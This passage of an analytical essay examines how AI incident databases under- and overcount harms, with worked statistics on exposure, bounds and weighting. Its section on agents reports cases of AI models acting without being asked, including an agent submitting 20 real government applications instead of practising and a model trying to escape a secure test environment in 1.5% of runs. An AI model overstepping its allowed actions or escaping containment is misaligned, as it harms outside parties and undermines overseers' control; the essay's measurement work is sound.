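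All 307 incidents were already in AIID, so the 1.3% measures how often a publicly known incident appears in filings. It does not measure how often a harm becomes public, so it is not an estimate of π. The study also leaves out most companies and incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla excluded 243 incidents because the companies were private, 398 because the entries named only individuals or generic actors, and 400 because they could not identify the organisation with enough confidence. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents studied.

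*Whose Risks Count?* found a similar figure in its larger collection, where companies themselves reported 33 of 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. But this study also began with known incidents, so it would miss any harm that a company disclosed but the databases did not contain. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, avoided this problem by starting with the filings. He used language models to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies, and found that seven reports disclosed an AI harm. In 2025, by contrast, 41% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk. Annual reports therefore do not seem to contain many harms that incident databases have missed.

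Companies rarely add their own accounts to AIID either. Its editors began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found such responses for 48 of 962 incidents. Almost everything in the database therefore comes from outside the companies, which usually know most about what went wrong.

### Duplicates, composite stories and false attributions

Databases also contain entries that should not count as separate harms, or as AI harms at all. For example, Mengesha and colleagues used the same procedure to review AIM's matches for chatbots and self-harm in two years, and kept only one of eight for 2024 and three of 77 for 2025. The counts were therefore inflated about eightfold in 2024 and 26-fold in 2025, so dividing every AIM count by a fixed number would not correct the inflation.

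AIID's human editors produce fewer duplicates, but their entries are still of different kinds. The 12 matching AIID entries for 2025 included individual cases, composite stories, and three reports of safety tests in which researchers deliberately got chatbots to give harmful answers. Such tests are useful evidence about a product, but they don't show that a user was harmed.

Attribution to AI can also be wrong. The OECD's monitor lists a worldwide communications outage as an AI incident, although the company denied that AI had caused it. The model that classified the story included the denial in its explanation, but gave as its reason that an AI system was among the services affected. Under that criterion, a power cut that disrupted an AI system would also count as an AI incident. The model applied a stricter standard to an article about the growing use of AI in cybercrime, which it classified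 as a hazard because the article described no specific attack. A researcher who counts only incidents would leave that article out.

An entry can also name the wrong company. Chincholikar and Chawla found that in 14 of their 307 incidents the named company had only provided the platform where the harm took place, and in another eight it was only mentioned. Such errors do not affect the total number of harms, but they could distort a comparison between companies.

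Researchers can also introduce errors when they interpret the entries. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down. Li and colleagues could not tell whether this had been the wrong decision, so they assumed the worst case and coded the incident as a significant harm. They applied this rule whenever a report left the outcome unclear, which probably makes the harms in their data look more severe than they were.

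Overcounting and under-reporting can occur together. Let D be the average number of entries for each harm event that the database records, and F the number of false entries. The expected number of entries is then

D × πN + F.

If 1,000 harms occur, π is 0.02, D is 1.5 and F is 10, the database gains 40 entries. That is twice the 20 harms it recorded, but only 4% of the 1,000 that occurred. Mengesha and colleagues argue on similar grounds that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The argument is weaker for rare harms that always make the news. If π is 1 and each of ten fatal accidents produces three entries, the count is three times too high.

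### Counting misbehaviour by AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing websites or running code. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases of their agents doing things nobody had asked for. These cases show how strongly an incident count depends on what a company looks for and what it chooses to publish.

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). All six arose during training or evaluation and involved unreleased models (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months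 after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). An outsider who counted the published cases in August would have missed most of the 19.

In between, on 26 September, Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating a much larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands. Her unnamed sources used "incident" to mean any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The total covered both companies and included both successful and failed attempts. Some episodes came from real-world use and others from internal tests, including tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

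If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 19 published cases are fewer than one in 1,000. This fraction is not a reporting probability, because the 19 cases are not a subset of the larger total. They come from one company, and a published case can contain many separate actions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's October disclosure. One of the company's models was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form but submitted 20 incomplete applications through the real website. The government processed none of them. An analyst could reasonably count this as one incident, 20 incidents or a near harm.

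The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents but that none were as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). If he was right, the average severity of the published cases will fall as OpenAI discloses the rest, even if its models behave no better.

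The larger number depends on how much testing the companies do. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a model misbehaves in 5% of 400,000 runs, the company has 20,000 incidents to investigate. With 40,000 runs it would have 2,000, even though the model would be no safer.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how closely it checks its agents' runs. Suppose two companies have agents that each misbehave in 1,000 of 100,000 runs. One company reviews a random 2% of its runs and finds about 20 cases. The other monitors every run and catches 60% of the misbehaviour, or 600 cases. If both publish everything they find, the more careful company appears 30 times as dangerous.

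Readers could correct for part of this if companies also published how many runs they had checked and how. Anthropic does so for some tests. According to Mills, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. This rate has a known denominator, unlike the 19 cases or the tens of thousands. But Anthropic had designed the tasks to be impossible to complete without escaping, so the 1.5% does not measure how often the model would try this in ordinary use.

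## Why a rising count does not show a rising harm rate

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about 50 between counts of this size, so chance does not explain the 55% rise. But people used AI much more in 2025, and journalists paid it more attention, so the count could have risen even if each use had become safer.

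### Exposure, harm rate and reporting probability

Let h stand for the harm rate, N/E. If a database records each harm event with probability π, the number of entries it gains in a period is on average

C = E × h × π.

To compare two periods, divide one product by the other:

C₂/C₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (π₂/π₁).

Suppose that reports of harm from a chatbot rise by half in a year while use triples. Then 1.5 = 3 × (h₂/h₁) × (π₂/π₁), where h is the harm rate and π is the reporting probability, so the two ratios multiply to 0.5. In the earlier chatbot example, 1,000,000 conversations led to 200 harm events and, with π at 0.05, 10 entries. If the next period has 3,000,000 conversations and 15 entries, the estimated harm rate depends on how π changed.

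| π in the second period | Harm events behind the 15 entries | Harm rate per 10,000 conversations | Harm rate relative to the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 300 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 375 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 750 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

If π was the same in both periods, an assumption called *stable reporting*, the harm rate halved. If π fell to 0.8 of its old value, the harm rate fell to about 0.63 of its own. If π fell to 0.4, the harm rate rose by a quarter. The harm rate rose if π fell by more than half, and we cannot tell from the entries or the conversation numbers whether it did. Modest changes could cause a fall of about that size, because π is the product of six filters and roughly halves if the pass rates of three of them each fall by 20%.

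### What changes the reporting probability

Press attention is the most obvious influence on the count. Atherton told Booth that the rise in AIID's count partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. Attention also moves between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts AIM's news reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme can lose share while its reports increase, so a shrinking share need not mean fewer harms.

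Attention can fade as a type of failure becomes familiar. An Air Canada chatbot made the news for inventing a refund policy in 2022, but a similar mistake would probably have to cost someone far more to make the news now.

New collection tools can change π suddenly. In November 2024 the OECD replaced AIM's older machine-learning classifier with language models, and it has been re-annotating earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a graph of AIM incidents that spans November 2024 combines two different measures, which affects any comparison between AIM's peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a month before the change. Stanford HAI prefers AIID as its main source because AIID's records are more stable, but AIID's editor also changes where he searches, as the Kosovo entries showed.

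Late reports make the most recent period look safer than it was. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 170 days for AIID incidents involving self-driving cars. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. Suppose 300 incidents from each year eventually enter a database, 70% of them by the following January and the rest a year later. In January 2026 the database would hold 300 incidents from 2024 and 210 from 2025, a 30% fall caused entirely by reporting delay. Counting each year's incidents the following January would give 210 for both years.

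Stanford HAI notes that AIID's totals for past years keep changing, so a comparison like this requires saved copies of the database. The rise from 233 to 362 also probably understates the growth in entries, because there has been less time to add incidents from 2025.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate exposure from the harm rate by estimating each for two periods, then label the harm by how the two changed. A harm is *Escalating* if exposure and the harm rate both rise, *Mitigating* if exposure rises but the harm rate falls, *Concentrating* if exposure falls but the harm rate rises, and *Receding* if both fall. If the evidence cannot settle either direction, the harm is *Unclassifiable*. The labels do not describe total harm, which can grow even for a *Mitigating* harm if exposure rises fast enough.

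Their main example is the study, introduced earlier, of US users who sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It compares 2025 with 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID matches | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| AIM matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| AIM individual cases, without duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
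| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

An analyst who divided the growth in AIM matches by the growth in conversations would conclude that the harm rate had more than tripled. Using AIID matches instead, the analyst would conclude that it had doubled, and using individual cases, that it had not changed. By the researchers' own estimates, it fell by almost half. If the analyst counted the harms described inside each AIID entry, the count would rise from 2 to at least 10,014, with almost all of the increase coming from two composite stories.

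To estimate exposure, the researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% were in the United States and scaled the result up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had estimated from its own data that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to every week to get the 4 million and 12 million conversations.

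The paper bases its harm rate on OpenAI's figures for how often its models gave undesired answers. It puts this rate at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The average was therefore 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, so harm per conversation fell to 1.67/3 ≈ 0.56 of its old value. The paper prints this fraction upside down, as 3/1.7. Since exposure tripled, the label is Mitigating, even though the number of harmful conversations grew by 1.6 million.

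Mengesha and colleagues give Mitigating a weight of 58.6%, Unclassifiable 31.6% and Escalating 9.8%. They allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, drew random values within roughly those ranges, and labelled every draw. The harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays nearly flat in the rest. A further adjustment treats draws that point in opposite directions as a sign of ignorance, which cuts the combined weight of Mitigating and Escalating to about 68%, the difference between 82% and 14%. The 58.6% is therefore lower than the model's probability that the harm rate fell, which is about 82%.

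The random draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the researchers calculated harm from exposure. An error in the number of users therefore changes both by the same factor and doesn't affect the harm rate. In this respect, the 58.6% is too conservative.

A bigger doubt is whether OpenAI's figures describe other companies' chatbots. ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so OpenAI's figures covered less of the market as they improved. Suppose ChatGPT's share averaged 75% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, and other chatbots gave poor answers 60% of the time in both years. The overall harm rate would have fallen from 60% to 43%, instead of to 33%. Other chatbots would have had to become much worse to cancel the fall completely, for example by going from 30% poor answers to 88%.

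The result is less secure if users of other chatbots are more likely to talk about suicide. Character platforms, where people chat with invented personas, are popular with teenagers, and most of the high-profile deaths involve teenagers. Suppose, for illustration, that users of other chatbots were five times as likely as ChatGPT users to have these conversations. Most of the relevant conversations would then take place outside ChatGPT, and a rise in those chatbots' poor answers from 50% to 60% would be enough to keep the overall harm rate flat. Few real figures are available. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of users who have such conversations with Gemini, the second-largest chatbot.

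The researchers also apply the 0.15% share, which OpenAI published in October 2025, to every week since January 2024. If the true share was always twice as high, both trends stay the same. But if people became more willing to confide in chatbots over those two years, exposure more than tripled.

The figures for poor answers come from "challenging" conversations, so they probably overstate how often ordinary ones went wrong. They also do not cover the models ChatGPT used before GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The assumed rate stays at 60% until July 2025, so the whole decline depends on improvements that OpenAI measured in its own later models. Those improvements were large, and Mitigating is the most plausible label, but most of the evidence for it is about one company.

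Mengesha and colleagues could not assign a label to three other harms: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. But nobody knows how many deepfake scams Americans were exposed to, so their success rate could have risen or fallen.

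### An index of incidents and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts a similar comparison for frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) as a whole. It divides an index of incidents by an index of usage, aiming for an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Each index is the average of its component series, which are set to 1 in 2023 where data existed.

| Series | Biases and gaps that its authors describe |
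|---|---|
| *Incidents* | |
| AIID entries on generative or frontier AI | Public attention brings in more reports, while routine failures get less coverage |
| OpenAI's disclosures: notices under EU law, moderation actions, child-safety reports | Better detection finds more cases; some notices are duplicates; some harms were prevented |
| Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts, child-safety reports | Better detection finds more cases; no data on bans for 2023 |
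| Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI | Filings depend on the legal market and are mostly American |
| *Usage* | |
| Monthly Gemini users | Measures the number of people, not how much they use AI |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | Same as for Gemini |
| Daily ChatGPT messages | No data for 2023 |
| Tokens, the pieces of text that models process | Reasoning models and AI in Google Search inflate the total |
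| Business spending on access to models, with double weight | Leaves out in-house models and ignores falling prices |

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The authors recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. It rose sharply when they left out both AIID and the lawsuits, which left only company disclosures on the incident side. They attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023.

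Leaving out series shows that the result does not depend on any one of them, but it cannot reveal a bias that several share. The ratio of the indices measures the change in h × π. If π fell to a fifth of its 2023 value, the harm rate h did not fall. If under-reporting in AIID has grown, as the authors suspect, the AIID series exaggerates the improvement.

They also argue that the estimated decline is conservative because company disclosures include harms that the companies prevented. This would be true only if prevented harms made up a growing share of the disclosures. A constant share would have no effect, because the index measures each series relative to its own starting value.

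The size of the decline also depends heavily on which series an analyst compares. AIID's count of these incidents roughly doubled from 2023 to 2025 while business spending grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by 91%. The index's measure of OpenAI's disclosures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. The second comparison matches one company's incidents with its own usage, but OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations, which would hide part of any improvement.

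A single policy change can distort such disclosures. When OpenAI ended a feature that let people find shared ChatGPT conversations through search, it removed the links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative in 2024, and the index excludes them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes only that usage is growing much faster than incidents. It describes three yearly data points as too few to establish a statistical trend, and the mix of lawsuits, bans and news stories as too varied for a precise measure of harm. Its data support that conclusion but do not establish that the harm rate fell by anything like 80%.

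### Do stable biases cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than levels because stable biases cancel when researchers use the same method in both periods. This holds exactly for reports per unit of exposure if π does not change. For example, a database that records one harm in 1,000 can still show that the harm rate has halved. Double counting also cancels if each recorded harm produces the same average number of entries in both periods.

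A constant number of false entries does not cancel out of the ratio between two years' counts, because it adds to each count instead of multiplying it. If 10 of 20 entries are false in one year and 10 of 30 are false in the next, the count rises by half but the number of genuine entries doubles.

The overall reporting rate can also change when the rate for each kind of harm stays the same. Suppose π is always 0.1 for public harms and 0.001 for private ones. In the first year, 1,000 public and 10,000 private harms produce 110 entries. In the second, 500 public and 40,000 private harms produce 90 entries. The count falls by 18% while the number of harms more than triples.

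The mix of recorded AI incidents has changed a great deal, so totals from different years cover different mixes of harms. Self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems AIID entries named most often before 2023, but Booth reports that deepfake video has since outnumbered all three combined. Looking at one kind of harm at a time reduces this problem but can leave very few entries to compare.

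The self-harm study allows a rough check on whether reporting was stable. AIM had 3.3 matches per million estimated harmful conversations in 2024 and 19 per million in 2025, almost six times as many. Duplicates and composite stories explain part of this increase, and there are too few individual cases to tell whether π changed.

A better check compares a database with a nearly complete record of the same harm. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these reports with monthly counts of AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025, and found a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for reporting delays, raised the correlation to at most 0.20.

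This is evidence against stable reporting, but it is weaker than it looks. AIID had at most four such incidents a month, so chance would weaken the correlation even if π never changed. For example, if California recorded 10 collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and AIID included a random 6% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.37. The AIID data also included crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Comparing yearly totals for the same set of crashes would be a fairer test.

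Where no complete record exists, researchers can still search the same news outlets with the same keywords for both years and count only reports that appeared within a set time after each event. This removes the effects of new tools and late reports, but not the effects of changes in what journalists choose to cover.

Abraham and colleagues try to correct for press attention by adjusting monthly deepfake counts for the number of Google searches for "deepfake". But a wave of deepfake scams would also increase those searches, so the adjustment could remove part of a genuine rise in harm.

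## Why reports do not determine the harm rate, and what bounds they give

Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in a month and each harm has a 1% chance of entering a database. The database gains ten entries on average. It also gains ten on average if the chatbot harms 100 people and each harm has a 10% chance of entering. An analyst who sees only the entries cannot tell these cases apart, although the chatbot harms ten times as many people in the first case.

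Collecting counts for longer hardly helps. If the number of harms were exactly the same every month, the monthly counts would vary slightly more in the first case, with a variance of 9.9 instead of 9.0, but detecting the difference would take about 1,000 months. In reality the number of harms also varies. If harms occur independently at a constant average rate, the counts follow the same Poisson distribution in both cases, so no number of months is enough to distinguish them.

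Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved a version of this for city complaint lines. In their model, problems such as fallen trees arise at a rate Λ, and residents report each problem at a rate λ for as long as it lasts. A problem that lasts for a time t goes unreported with probability e^(−λt), so the city learns of new problems at the rate

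Λ × (1 − average of e^(−λt)).

Suppose every fallen tree lies in the street for ten days. If ten trees fall each day and each attracts 0.1 reports a day, the city learns of about 6.3 trees a day. It would learn of about the same number if 66 trees fell each day and each attracted 0.01 reports a day. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using repeat reports of the same tree, which a count of reported trees leaves out.

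A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind available, combined with the stated assumptions, would determine it exactly. A count of entries identifies the product πN but neither π nor N, so every correction needs outside information. An analyst might get the reporting probabilities from a survey of victims, or use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many harms both missed. If the analyst assumes that reporting is stable, the counts give the change in the harm rate but not its level. A random sample of conversations or users measures harm without relying on reports.

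### Bounds instead of a single estimate

When the outside information is too weak to determine the harm rate, an analyst can still work out which values are possible. Economists call this *partial identification*. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains it using missing data. Suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen users whether its chatbot has harmed them. Of the 600 who answer, 30 say yes. If the chatbot harmed none of the other 400, the share of harmed users is 3%, and if it harmed all of them, 43%. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the answers are missing. Asking more people would not narrow it if 40% of them still did not reply.

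Researchers often assume that the people who did not answer resemble those who did, which here gives an estimate of 5%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside ideal experiments.

An incident database doesn't record what happened to almost all of a product's users. Suppose a product has 10 million users and the database contains 12 verified reports of harm, each about a different user. The product harmed at least 12 people, or 1.2 per million. It could have harmed all 10 million, because the database contains no information about the other 9,999,988. Assumptions about how likely a harm is to be reported narrow this range.

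| Assumed share of harms reported | Lowest harm rate per million users | Highest harm rate per million users |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 1.2 | 1,000,000 |
| Between 0.1% and 10% | 12 | 1,200 |
| Between 1% and 10% | 12 | 120 |
| Exactly 1% | 120 | 120 |

In the second row, 12 reports could represent from 12/0.1 = 120 to 12/0.001 = 12,000 harms, or 12 to 1,200 per million users. This range is hundredfold because the assumed reporting probabilities differ by a factor of 100. Chance widens it to about 6 to 2,100 per million, since a count of 12 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 21. With 1,200 reports from a billion users, chance would matter much less, but the range of 12 to 1,200 per million would remain.

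Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are less likely to be true, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how economists calculate the range under progressively stronger or weaker assumptions and look for an acceptable balance between narrowness and credibility.

Even an assumption that looks cautious can be badly wrong. The AIID has 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025. The assumed reporting rate of 0.1% to 10% would put the total at 12,000 or less, far below the 4 million that Mengesha and colleagues estimated.

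*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) addresses a similar problem. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Confirmed cases gave a lower limit on infections, but with no assumption about untested people, the range of possible infection rates was more than 99 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because testing was mostly for those with symptoms or close contact with a case. They also assumed that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong. Together these assumptions put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

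The same approach does not work with an incident database, because the upper limit in Illinois depended on people who had tested negative, and a database contains only the equivalent of positive tests. But a company that reviews suspicious conversations has the equivalent of both positive and negative tests. Suppose its reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and find 30 harmful ones. If flagged conversations are at least as likely to be harmful as the rest, at most about 3% of all conversations are harmful.

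### When a count is a true lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues call the number of recorded harms a "hard lower bound" on the true number. This is correct if each entry counted describes a different harm that really happened, that AI played a part in, and that falls within the period and population being studied.

Some AIID entries do not meet these conditions because they describe near harms or allegations that may be false. Paeth and colleagues give the example of a near harm in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the same point about lawsuits, where a plausible legal theory does not establish that the harm occurred. The OECD also records hazards, or possible harms, in AIM, and these do not belong in a lower bound.

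If two of the 12 reports in the earlier example were duplicates and three others described harm that AI did not cause, only seven would count. The lower limit would fall from 1.2 to 0.7 per million, and the range of 12 to 1,200 would become 7 to 700.

A count of unchecked reports is below the true number of harms if the database misses more harms than it wrongly adds. For well-reported harms, the count may equal or exceed the true number.

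For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, AIID had six individual cases, and AIM had three cases involving four harms. Some cases may be in both, so without checking for overlap, the safe lower bound is six rather than the combined ten. The 10,014 harms attributed to the AIID entries are not a safe lower bound either, because most come from composite stories.

An inflated lower bound makes little difference when the main estimate is 4 million. It would matter more for a harm with better reporting, because Mengesha and colleagues' method rules out any total below the lower bound.

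### How large a reporting difference would explain a gap

A *sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose product A has 30 reports per million users and product B has 10. The ratio of their report rates, 3, equals the ratio of their harm rates multiplied by the ratio of their reporting probabilities. If harms from A are three times as likely to enter the database as harms from B, the two products have the same harm rate.

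If an analyst assumes that neither product's harms are more than twice as likely as the other's to enter the database, then A's harm rate is between 1.5 and 6 times B's. The analyst does not need to know either reporting probability. If the analyst assumed only that each probability was between 0.1% and 10%, A's harm rate could be anywhere from 0.03 to 300 times B's.

False reports can also create a gap between groups. VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, proved a result for health studies that covers both problems. It uses two ratios, which compare how likely a report is in the first group with how likely it is in the second. One ratio is for people who were harmed, and the other is for people who were not. If the first group's true risk is at least as high as the second's, the true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided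 by the larger of these two ratios. An observed ratio of 3 could therefore be explained away only if at least one of them were 3 or more.

For example, suppose both products have five genuine reports per million users, but A has 25 false ones and B has five. The totals are again 30 and 10, even though the harm rates and reporting probabilities are equal. Unharmed users greatly outnumber harmed ones, so even a tiny chance of a false report can have this effect.

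### Bounds and E-values for automation risk

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski's bounds and the E-value with AI incident databases to test whether failures are more likely to cause harm when AI systems act with less human oversight. Because these databases favour highly visible events, they suggest using bounds to show how much of an observed difference selection could explain. They state that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, but they do not derive them or apply either method to incident data.

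The range of possible values widens quickly as more incidents go unreported. Suppose a database contains 30 incidents involving highly automated systems and 10 involving closely supervised ones, and both kinds of system are used equally. If 90% of incidents are unreported, 360 are missing. If all of those involved supervised systems, the totals would be 30 automated and 370 supervised. If all involved automated systems, the totals would be 390 and 10. The true ratio of automated to supervised incidents could therefore be anywhere from 0.08 to 39. Without further assumptions, the analyst can conclude that automated systems caused more incidents only if less than a third of all incidents are unreported.

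The E-value addresses a different problem, called confounding. Companies in dangerous industries might automate more and also have more harmful failures, so automation would be associated with harm even if it did not cause any. The E-value measures how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. For an observed risk ratio RR, it is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

If the risk ratio between automation and harm is 3, the E-value is about 5.4. To explain the whole association, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least 5.4 with both automation and harm. If one of these were lower, the other would have to be higher.

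The E-value does not suit under-reporting, because a difference in reporting probabilities changes the count directly. A reporting ratio of 3 is enough to explain an observed ratio of 3, so an analyst who used the E-value of 5.4 as the threshold would overestimate how secure the finding is. The E-value can still be useful after a correction for reporting. If harms from automated systems are 1.5 times as likely to be reported, the ratio falls from 3 to 2, which has an E-value of 3.4.

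*Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) develops a similar measure for selection bias. To explain away a ratio of 3, selection bias would require four associations of about 2.9 each. But the method compares the share of selected people who were harmed in each group. In a database that contains only harmed people, that share is 100% in both groups, so the ratio is always 1. It would be better suited to a survey of users in which some people did not respond.

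Any such threshold has to be judged against actual differences in reporting. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to name possible confounders and compare the E-value with associations found in earlier studies, and the same advice makes sense for reporting ratios. In New York, Liu and colleagues found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of residents of Queens, after allowing for the type of problem. If reporting can differ this much within one city's complaint system, a threefold gap in reports between two AI products is weak evidence that one is more harmful.

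### Are wide bounds useful?

Some statisticians think that bounds like 12 to 1,200 are too wide to be worth reporting. According to Manski, William Cochran helped propose a worst-case calculation for missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar criticism of worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment, which often include zero and so do not show whether the treatment helps or harms. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and the range of 12 to 1,200 spans exactly two.

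*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) argues that even fairly wide bounds are informative and show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. Manski adds that researchers who disagree about strong assumptions may still agree on the bounds that follow from weak ones.

Wide bounds can also rule out a misleading figure. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed COVID-19 infections had died by 6 April 2020, but Manski and Molinari calculated that the death rate among all infected people was at most 8.6%. Similarly, if deaths are at least as likely to enter a database as other AI harms, the share of deaths among its entries is an upper limit on their share among all AI harms, apart from chance and errors in the entries.

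How narrow the range must be depends on the decision. If a regulator would act on any harm rate above 1 per million users, the 12 verified reports already justify action. If the threshold were 5,000 per million, the upper limit of 1,200 per million would justify waiting, provided that at least 0.1% of harms are reported. If the threshold were 100 per million, the decision would depend on whether more or less than 1.2% of harms are reported, so the regulator would know to investigate the reporting rate.

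When further investigation is impossible, Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best choice, is smallest. Suppose the harm rate is between 12 and 1,200 per million users, and a safeguard would prevent all the harm but cost as much as 300 harms per million. The largest possible loss is 900 without the safeguard (1,200 − 300) and 288 with it (300 − 12), so under this rule the regulator would require it. If the regulator learned that at least 0.24% of harms were reported, the upper limit on the harm rate would fall to 500. The largest possible loss without the safeguard would then be 200, so the regulator would not require it.

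## Weighting reports by the chance of being reported

An analyst who knew the reporting probability of every recorded harm could estimate a single harm rate instead of a range. A harm with a reporting probability of 0.01 is reported once in every 100 occurrences on average, so the analyst would count each report as 100 harms. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*, and the resulting total is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952.

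### How the weights work

If the harm in report i had probability πᵢ of being reported, the estimated number of harms is the sum of 1/πᵢ over all the reports. Each harm adds 1/πᵢ to this sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1. The estimate is unbiased if every harm has some chance of being reported. The estimated total severity is the sum of xᵢ/πᵢ, where xᵢ is the severity of the harm in report i. Dividing this total by the estimated number of harms gives the estimated average severity.

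In the earlier example, 900 mild harms, 90 moderate ones and 10 severe ones produced 28 expected reports.

| Severity | Expected reports | π | Weight (1/π) | Estimated harms | Estimated total severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.01 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 28 | | | 1,000 | 2,800 |

The estimated average severity is 2,800/1,000 = 2.8, which is correct. Without weights, the same 28 reports have an average of 39.

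### Rarely reported and never reported harms

The actual number of reports varies by chance, and large weights magnify this variation. With ten reports of mild harms instead of nine, the estimate would rise from 1,000 harms to 1,100. If harms enter the database independently, the variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ over all harms. Here that is about 90,000, with 99% of it from mild harms. The standard deviation is therefore about 300, and most estimates fall between 400 and 1,600. The average severity varies less. With six mild reports instead of nine, the estimated number of harms falls to 700, but the average severity rises only to 3.6.

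The estimate varies much more if harms are reported together. Suppose all 900 mild harms came from one credit-scoring model, and a lawsuit had a 1% chance of revealing all of them. Usually the database would contain none of them, and the analyst would estimate 100 harms. One time in 100 it would contain all 900, and the analyst would estimate 90,100. The estimates would still average 1,000, though neither would be close to that number.

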